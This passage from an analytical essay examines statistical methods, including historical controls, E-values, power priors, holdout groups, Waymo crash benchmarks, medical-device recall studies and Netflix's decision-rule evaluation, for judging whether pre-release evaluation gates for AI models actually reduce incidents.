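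The same classifier should sort the sessions from both periods into kinds, so that the categories are applied consistently. The FDA gives an example of inconsistency: doctors may put two patients who drink the same amount into different categories for alcohol use. It also suggests setting a limit in advance on how much the groups may still differ after weighting.

Reweighting fails when a kind of session is missing from one period. If people let the new model run a company's servers for days and nobody used the old one that way, the old records contain nothing to compare. The analyst can leave those sessions out, but the result won't cover what may be the most dangerous use. Reweighting can also remove part of the gate's real effect if the gate changed the mix of sessions, for instance by restricting access for risky users.

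### Looking for confounds that nobody recorded

Regrading and reweighting correct only for known differences. König and colleagues point out that no analysis of existing records can test whether two groups would have had the same outcomes without the treatment. An analyst can still look for signs that the comparison is biased.

A developer can check for confounds by measuring a negative-control outcome, which the suspected confounds would affect but the gate could not. Suppose the gate tests only whether a model helps with hacking, and the developer also records how often agents delete files by mistake, using the same sessions and grader. If hacking incidents and mistaken deletions both fall by half, a change in users or the grader is a more likely explanation than the gate.

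If mistaken deletions don't change, that is mildly reassuring, but a confound could still affect hacking alone. The check also assumes that the gate has no effect on deletions. That is doubtful if failed models are retrained, because retraining can have side effects like those in the repair study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner.

The other check is a sensitivity analysis. In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a measure called the E-value. If R is the rate before the gate divided by the rate after it, then

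E = R + √(R(R − 1))

To explain away the whole difference, a confound would have to be E times as common before the gate as after it and multiply the incident rate by E. If either factor is smaller than E, the other must be larger. For a fall from 32 to 24 per million, R is 1.33 and E is 2. A kind of use that doubles the risk and was twice as common before the gate would be enough to explain the fall.

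The gate had no effect, yet the raw fall from 40 to 20 has an E-value of 3.4, which seems reassuring. High-risk sessions were twice as common before the gate as after it, and their incident rate was 16 times that of other sessions. A confound with links of strength a and b can inflate R by up to a factor of ab/(a + b − 1), here 32/17, or 1.88. The change in sessions inflated R by a factor of 1.6, and the change of grader inflated it by the remaining 1.25. The E-value doesn't cover changes in measurement, so the analyst should calculate it only after the bridging run and compare it with the strongest confounds already found.

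### Adjusting for time when the controls came earlier

Medical statisticians have also developed ways to use old controls alongside current ones. One comes from platform trials, which test several drugs against a shared control group and let drugs join or leave during the trial. If a drug joins in the third year, the controls from the first two years are called non-concurrent, because those patients could not have been assigned to it.

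The FDA's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), also a draft, recommends comparing patients on each drug only with those who could have received it but were randomly assigned to the control group. Including earlier control patients makes the estimate more precise, but patients and standard care change over time. The FDA accepts earlier controls in rare cases, if the sponsor gets the agency's agreement before the trial and repeats the analysis without them. It warns that adjusting for time trends may still leave bias.

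A simple adjustment treats each result as the sum of three parts:

outcome = control level + shift for the period + effect of the treatment

Groups that run through both periods show how large the shift is. The assumption is that the shift is the same for every group.

The closest equivalent in AI is an old model that stays available after its gated successor launches. Suppose the old model has 40 incidents per million sessions before the launch and 30 after it, and the new model has 24. The rate fell by 16 between the old model before the launch and the new model, but the old model's own rate also fell by 10, which leaves a difference of 6.

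That difference still includes more than the gate's effect. In a platform trial, the drug is the only planned difference between patients assigned to it and their concurrent controls, but a new generation of models differs from the last in many ways besides the gate. If the gate was introduced with the new generation, every gated model is new and every ungated one is old, so no regression can separate the gate's effect from that of the other changes. The assumption of an equal shift is also doubtful, because users choose their model. Those who want an agent for risky work may switch to the new model first, which would lower the old model's rate.

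### Discounting old data that fit badly

Another method gives old data less weight than current data. In a power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced in 2000, the analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1. For a simple incident rate, each old session then counts as a fraction a of a current one:

control rate = (x + a·x₀) / (n + a·n₀)

Here x and n are the numbers of incidents and sessions for the current controls, and x₀ and n₀ are the same counts for the old controls. Suppose the developer keeps one million current sessions on a version without the gate and records 30 incidents in them. The old data contain 400 incidents in ten million sessions, and the gated version has 24 incidents per million sessions.

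| Weight a | Control rate per million | Estimated gate effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (old data count fully) | 39.1 | −15.1 |
| 0.1 | 35.0 | −11.0 |
| 0 (old data ignored) | 30.0 | −6.0 |

The analyst can fix the value of *a* in advance or use a method that lowers it when old and current controls disagree. The FDA mentions hierarchical models, which estimate how much groups differ and borrow less when they differ more. These methods assume that any important difference between old and current controls will show up in the data.

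With few current controls, a difference from the old controls may not show up. With 30 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the current rate runs from about 20 to 43 per million. The old rate of 40 lies inside it, so the method may detect little conflict and borrow heavily from the old controls, even if the true rate has fallen to 30. Without any current controls, as in the 40-to-20 example, the data can't show how badly the old controls fit.

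An analyst also needs many earlier generations to estimate how much incident rates vary between them, and a developer may have only three comparable ones. With three values from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. How much the analysis borrows from earlier generations then depends mostly on the analyst's assumptions.

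In *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA asks sponsors to justify why old data are relevant and to simulate what would happen if the old data conflicted with the new. One example is Rebyota, a treatment to prevent a gut infection from recurring, which the agency approved in 2022. Its main trial borrowed data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product. An AI developer rarely has comparable data, because its earlier data concern a different model and usually have no control group.

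### What no adjustment repairs

A developer that has deleted a retired model can't test that model on today's tasks. The developer can still regrade stored transcripts, but these cover only what people asked at the time. Without the transcripts, it also can't measure how a new grader would change the old results.

No adjustment can separate the effects of safeguards introduced on the same day. Knowing their combined effect may be enough to decide whether to keep the whole package, but not whether the gate was worth its delays. The developer could learn more later by randomly varying one safeguard among users, if that is safe.

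When a single developer adopts a gate, the result is one observation of the gate's effect, however many sessions follow. Suppose that developer's incident rates vary between model generations with a standard deviation of 8 per million, for reasons unrelated to any gate. The difference between two generations then has a standard deviation of 8 × √2, or 11.3, and 95% of differences lie within about 22 of zero. Ordinary variation could therefore produce a fall of 20, even if the confidence interval based on sessions were only a few points wide.

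If the assumptions of difference-in-differences hold, a comparison with developers that have no gate can remove the effect of industry-wide shocks. But König and colleagues note that the effects of a change can differ between model families, so an average across many developers' models may not hold for any particular developer.

### When a historical comparison can persuade

The FDA's 2026 draft describes when an external control can support a claim that a drug works. Several of its conditions resemble Pocock's. Others are that the course of the untreated disease is well known, the outcome is objective, the start dates are comparable, and the estimated effect is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

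The FDA cites ICH E10, a 2001 international guideline on control groups, for the view that externally controlled trials are most convincing when the expected effect is large. Cancer researchers often test a drug without a control group when the outcome is whether tumours shrink, because tumours rarely shrink on their own.

A gate could meet a similar standard. Suppose agents have published customers' passwords in 38 to 42 of every million sessions in each of the past 12 months, across three models and a changing set of users. In the month the gate takes effect, the rate falls to 2 and stays there. The developer uses the same grader throughout, and the last ungated model still scores about 40 when rerun on current tasks. The old rate is about 20 times the new one, which gives an E-value of 39.5, so a confound would have to be extremely strong to explain the fall. If the gate was the only thing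 that changed that month, it is the best explanation. If the new model also came with a new password filter, the filter could be responsible.

The FDA advises sponsors to consider a design other than external controls when the expected effect is modest. It also recommends against using external controls to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one. That warning applies to a developer that replaces an expensive gate with a cheaper one and reports that incidents haven't risen. A less sensitive grader or a safer mix of sessions could hide a real increase, so the developer should run both gates over the same period.

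## Learning from gated AI releases that have outcome data

Self-driving cars, AI medical devices and new features of online products all pass some kind of gate before the public uses them, and researchers have studied what happened afterwards. None of these studies compares gated releases with ungated ones, so they can be used to answer only narrower questions than whether the gate worked.

### How Waymo approves a release

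Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities and reviews each new version of its driving system before deploying it. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the review's twelve criteria. Several concern how the car drives. Engineers predict its collision rate from road tests, past operation and simulation, and compare the prediction with a rate for human drivers. They also check whether the car obeys traffic rules, how often it blocks other vehicles, and how it behaves near pedestrians and cyclists. Other criteria concern the engineers' work, such as whether they completed the planned safety analyses and dealt with known risks on time.

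One criterion covers emergencies that other road users cause by acting unexpectedly. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how Waymo tests the system's response. Waymo compares the results with a reference model, such as one of an unimpaired driver who always watches the danger.

Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation. The specialist in charge of each method reports the results, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can also approve a release with limits, such as no driving in dense fog, a cap on the fleet's mileage, or a gradual rollout across the fleet.

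Waymo combines the twelve results by judgement, with no fixed order of priority, and Favarò and colleagues do not publish the numerical targets. They report that a single event has blocked an entire deployment but don't identify the event. An outsider therefore can't work out which result would stop a release, and the same is true of the AI companies' policies.

### What the crash records show

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two papers by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. In the earlier paper, which covered 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The later paper covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

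Waymo publishes regular updates. The latest covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The serious-injury figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. The count of 3 could still rise, because Waymo lists a crash's severity as unknown until it obtains the police report.

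Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported a 94% reduction at 220 million. This rise is weak evidence that newer versions drive more safely, because each update includes all the earlier miles and a difference of one or two crashes would change the percentage by as much.

### How the human benchmark works

The benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road the comparison covers, which exclude freeways.

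It then adjusts for location, because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. Like the reweighting of AI sessions to a common mix, this gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. If those areas are more dangerous, a plain city average would understate Waymo's advantage. The adjustment does not account for time of day.

Waymo's published reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (65%), mostly because San Francisco's human benchmark is higher. The benchmarks are 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's own rates are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86.

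Human crashes are also reported less completely than Waymo's. US regulators require Waymo to report even minor contact that causes damage, while many human drivers never call the police after a crash. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those reductions look smaller than they are.

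The correction has a larger effect on the estimated number of injuries prevented. In September 2026 Waymo claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injury, based on 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts. Without the correction, the estimate would be about 513 crashes prevented. Some correction is reasonable, but the national estimate may not fit these cities, so "at least" is too strong.

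Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data omit such vehicles too. This makes the two counts comparable, but both miss a driver who causes a crash without making contact.

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage.

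*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, whose work is closer to a robotaxi's than ordinary driving is. Waymo's cars had fewer crashes per mile, but the study was early and the numbers were small.

### Better than human drivers, with or without the gate

These comparisons are good evidence that the released system has fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. The most serious remaining confound is any difference in driving conditions or reporting that the benchmark doesn't account for, but that difference would have to be very large to explain an 82% reduction.

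The evidence for the release gate's effect is much weaker. Suppose the gate blocks one in five versions, and the blocked versions would have had 1.0 injury crashes per million miles instead of 0.67. Without the gate, the average would be 0.74, still 80% below the human benchmark. The gate would have prevented 9% of the system's injury crashes, but the comparison with human drivers would barely change. The main confound is the quality of Waymo's engineering, which could produce safe cars even if the final review never rejected a version.

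Waymo could learn more from its gradual rollouts, during which some cars in a city run the new version while others still run the old one. If Waymo chose at random which cars got the update first, the cars still on the old version would be a concurrent control. Comparing the two groups would show whether approved versions improve on their predecessors. Publishing each version's predicted collision rate next to the observed one would show how well the gate's scores predict behaviour on the road. Neither comparison would show how the blocked versions would have driven.

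AI developers could adopt the common reporting rules used for driverless cars and count sessions or agent hours instead of miles. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack such a count. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses a method that doesn't need one, because it compares the mix of crash types instead of their rates. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, their rate must have fallen by more than the overall rate, or risen by less. An analyst could use the same method to find out which types of AI incident have become rarer relative to others, but not whether incidents as a whole have become rarer.

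Developers of frontier models would find it harder to copy the benchmark and the sample size. Human drivers do the same job as a robotaxi, but there is no obvious human benchmark for a model that helps thousands of people write software and helps a few of them attack software. A large enough sample is hard to get because severe harms are rare. At the current benchmark rate, human drivers would have had only about 1.5 serious crashes in the 7.1 million miles covered by Kusano and colleagues' first paper, so even a perfect record would have proved little. Waymo needed many more miles to measure serious injuries, but a model developer can't wait for a similar number of catastrophes.

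### Recalls of AI medical devices

The FDA clears most AI medical devices through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route does not require a prospective test on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the reason for 109 of the recalls.

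Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance. This is a share of recalls, not devices, and some devices had several recalls. By the study's estimates, 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two years after that, so the risk of a first recall was highest in the first year.

Lee and colleagues compared devices whose public FDA summaries reported clinical validation with devices whose summaries did not. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance period and medical specialty.

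Company type was more strongly associated with recalls. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (2.4 to 14.6). These companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, and call for more research.

How heavily the devices were used could also explain the difference, and the study did not adjust for it. Suppose two equally flawed devices each make a noticeable error once in 10,000 uses, and the manufacturer recalls a device when someone notices an error. A device that hospitals use 1,000 times has a 10% chance of being recalled, while one used 20,000 times has an 86% chance. The recall data fit this explanation, since the published totals work out to about 10,500 units per recall for public companies and about 1,500 for other companies. But these figures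 include only recalled devices and count units, not uses, so they can't show whether heavier use caused the difference.

Differences in use could also distort the result for validation, if unvalidated devices are used more widely for reasons that company type doesn't capture. Recalls are rare enough to treat the odds ratio of 2.8 as a risk ratio, which gives an E-value of about 5.0. To explain the whole association, wide use would have to be about five times as common among unvalidated devices and raise the risk of recall about fivefold. A factor of 2.6 for each would be enough to bring the lower end of the confidence interval to 1. A confound of that size is plausible, because some products reach a few clinics and others reach thousands.

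A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a weaker association among 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. Devices with missing information on clinical studies had 1.39 times the rate of recall (95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52). This interval is compatible with no association and with one as strong as Lee and colleagues found. The two studies classified evidence differently and used different statistical models, and Ren and colleagues' method pulls uncertain effects towards zero. Ren and colleagues also estimated a higher rate of recall for devices that people had used incorrectly, though the interval for that estimate just included no difference.

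Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the US health department "is not able to confirm" the numbers in the *JAMA Health Forum* study, which does not show that they are wrong. The limits of the data matter more, because a device without validation in its public summary may still have been tested privately, and manufacturers may fix faults through software updates that nobody labels as recalls.

All the devices in both studies had passed the FDA's gate, so neither study can show what clearance achieves. The studies do provide evidence on whether a stricter gate that requires clinical validation would reduce recalls. Even if it did, regulators would have to weigh that benefit against delaying devices that are already sound, since about 94% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study had no recall.

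When an AI company withdraws a model or switches off a feature, it makes a decision similar to a recall. The number of withdrawals depends on how safe the product is, how many people use it, and how closely the company monitors it. Comparisons between developers should therefore account for usage and measure harm separately from the company's response to it. Each developer has only a few releases, so it would also have far too few withdrawals to repeat either study's analysis.

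### Why shipped experiments promise too much

Online companies make many more gated decisions. They give a new feature to a random group of users, compare the results with those of other users, and ship the feature if it passes a fixed test. At the end of the year, they may add up the measured gains from everything they shipped.

That total is usually too high because some features pass thanks to a lucky sample, and the company keeps those results while discarding the unlucky ones. *Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) addresses this problem at Airbnb and proposes a way to correct the total.

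The error, known as the winner's curse, is a form of regression to the mean, so it grows with the share of noise in the measured effects. If the true effects of features are normally distributed around zero with a variance of 1, and each experiment adds normally distributed noise with the same variance, the true gain is on average half the measured one. If the company runs 100 experiments and ships every feature that measures above 1.96, it will ship about 8 features. Their measured gains will total about 21.6, but their true gains will total only about 10.8.

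*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that the bias grows with the noise and the strictness of the threshold, and shrinks when true effects are large. A stricter gate can therefore select better features whose effects are more overstated. *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, by Kessler at Amazon, shows that the bias can also overstate what a product group has achieved and lead the company to misallocate resources. His Bayesian correction works if the company's assumptions about the spread of true effects are right.

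Frontier developers make the same mistake if they report the best checkpoint's safety score as the model's expected performance instead of running a sealed evaluation. They may also count some prevented harm twice if they add up the measured benefits of several safeguards, because two filters can stop the same bad answer.

### Measuring the total with a holdout group

A holdout group avoids both errors. Martini, an economist who used to work at LinkedIn, describes it as one cumulative experiment that compares users who have all the winning features with users who have none. The company chooses the group at random and does not use its results to select the features, so luck in the earlier experiments can't inflate the final comparison. The comparison also accounts for any overlap between features.

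The comparison group, or holdout, is users of the old version over the same period, so changes in season or news affect both groups. The strongest remaining threat to the comparison is spillover, for instance if users with the new features change what the holdout users see. The result also measures the effect of all the new features together, so it doesn't show which one helped.

Eppo, which sells software for experiments, warns that it is hard to make a holdout large enough without millions of users. Engineers also have to maintain the old version, and the holdout users miss out on improvements.

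An AI developer could measure the combined effect of its safeguards on common, mild problems by using a holdout, a random group without those safeguards. It would need about 2.4 million sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 10 incidents per million sessions, and about 2.4 billion to detect the same halving in harms a thousand times rarer. The developer also could not justify withholding protection against severe harm, so this method is much better suited to studying needless refusals or invented sources than help with weapons.

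### Comparing whole decision rules at Netflix

A company can also ask whether a different gate would have made better decisions. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) examines this question using 123 past experiments at Netflix. A decision rule here determines which version of a product feature to launch based on an experiment's results, so it is an evaluation gate.

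Netflix cares about long-term goals, such as keeping subscribers, that short experiments measure poorly. Its rules therefore rely on a proxy, a quicker measure that should predict the goal. A proxy can mislead in the same way as a safety score. For example, people who click a lot may be loyal customers, but a feature that increases clicks by adding clickbait doesn't make anyone more loyal.

Applying each rule to the old results and adding up the gains would bring back the winner's curse. Chou and colleagues avoid it by choosing with one part of the data and measuring with another:

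1. Randomly divide the users in each past experiment into groups, for example ten.
2. Apply the decision rule to nine groups and note which version it selects.
3. Measure how that version did on the long-term goal in the tenth group.
4. Repeat this with each group left out in turn, and average the results over all experiments.

The estimate is slightly too low because each decision uses only part of the data, but using more groups reduces this error. Running more experiments of the same size does not reduce the error in the simple method.

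Under its existing rule, Netflix launched the version with the largest statistically significant gain on the old proxy. One alternative applied the same rule to a new proxy. A second, looser alternative chose the version with the largest gain on the new proxy, as long as either proxy showed a significant gain. The second alternative scored far higher than the first under the simple method, but about the same under the corrected method.

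Chou and colleagues estimate that the looser rule would have raised the total gain by 33% compared with the existing rule. The evidence is only suggestive, because the p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Netflix adopted the rule because the possible gain was large and the change was easy to make. The researchers had tried several other rules, and choosing the best of several can exaggerate its advantage too.

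The comparison group is the same set of experiments under the old rule, which removes differences between periods and products. The main weakness is that this assumes a launch decision in one experiment doesn't change the effects in another. If two features do the same job, launching the first makes the second less useful, and a rule that launches both will look better than it is.

The method works because every version tested had real users, including the versions that Netflix never launched. A developer of frontier models could use it to choose thresholds for warnings or filters already tested on random groups of users. The developer could also compare release rules on small models by running them all in a closed environment, regardless of their scores. It could not use the method on its past frontier releases, because there are far fewer of them than Netflix's 123 experiments and there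 is no outcome data for the rejected candidates.
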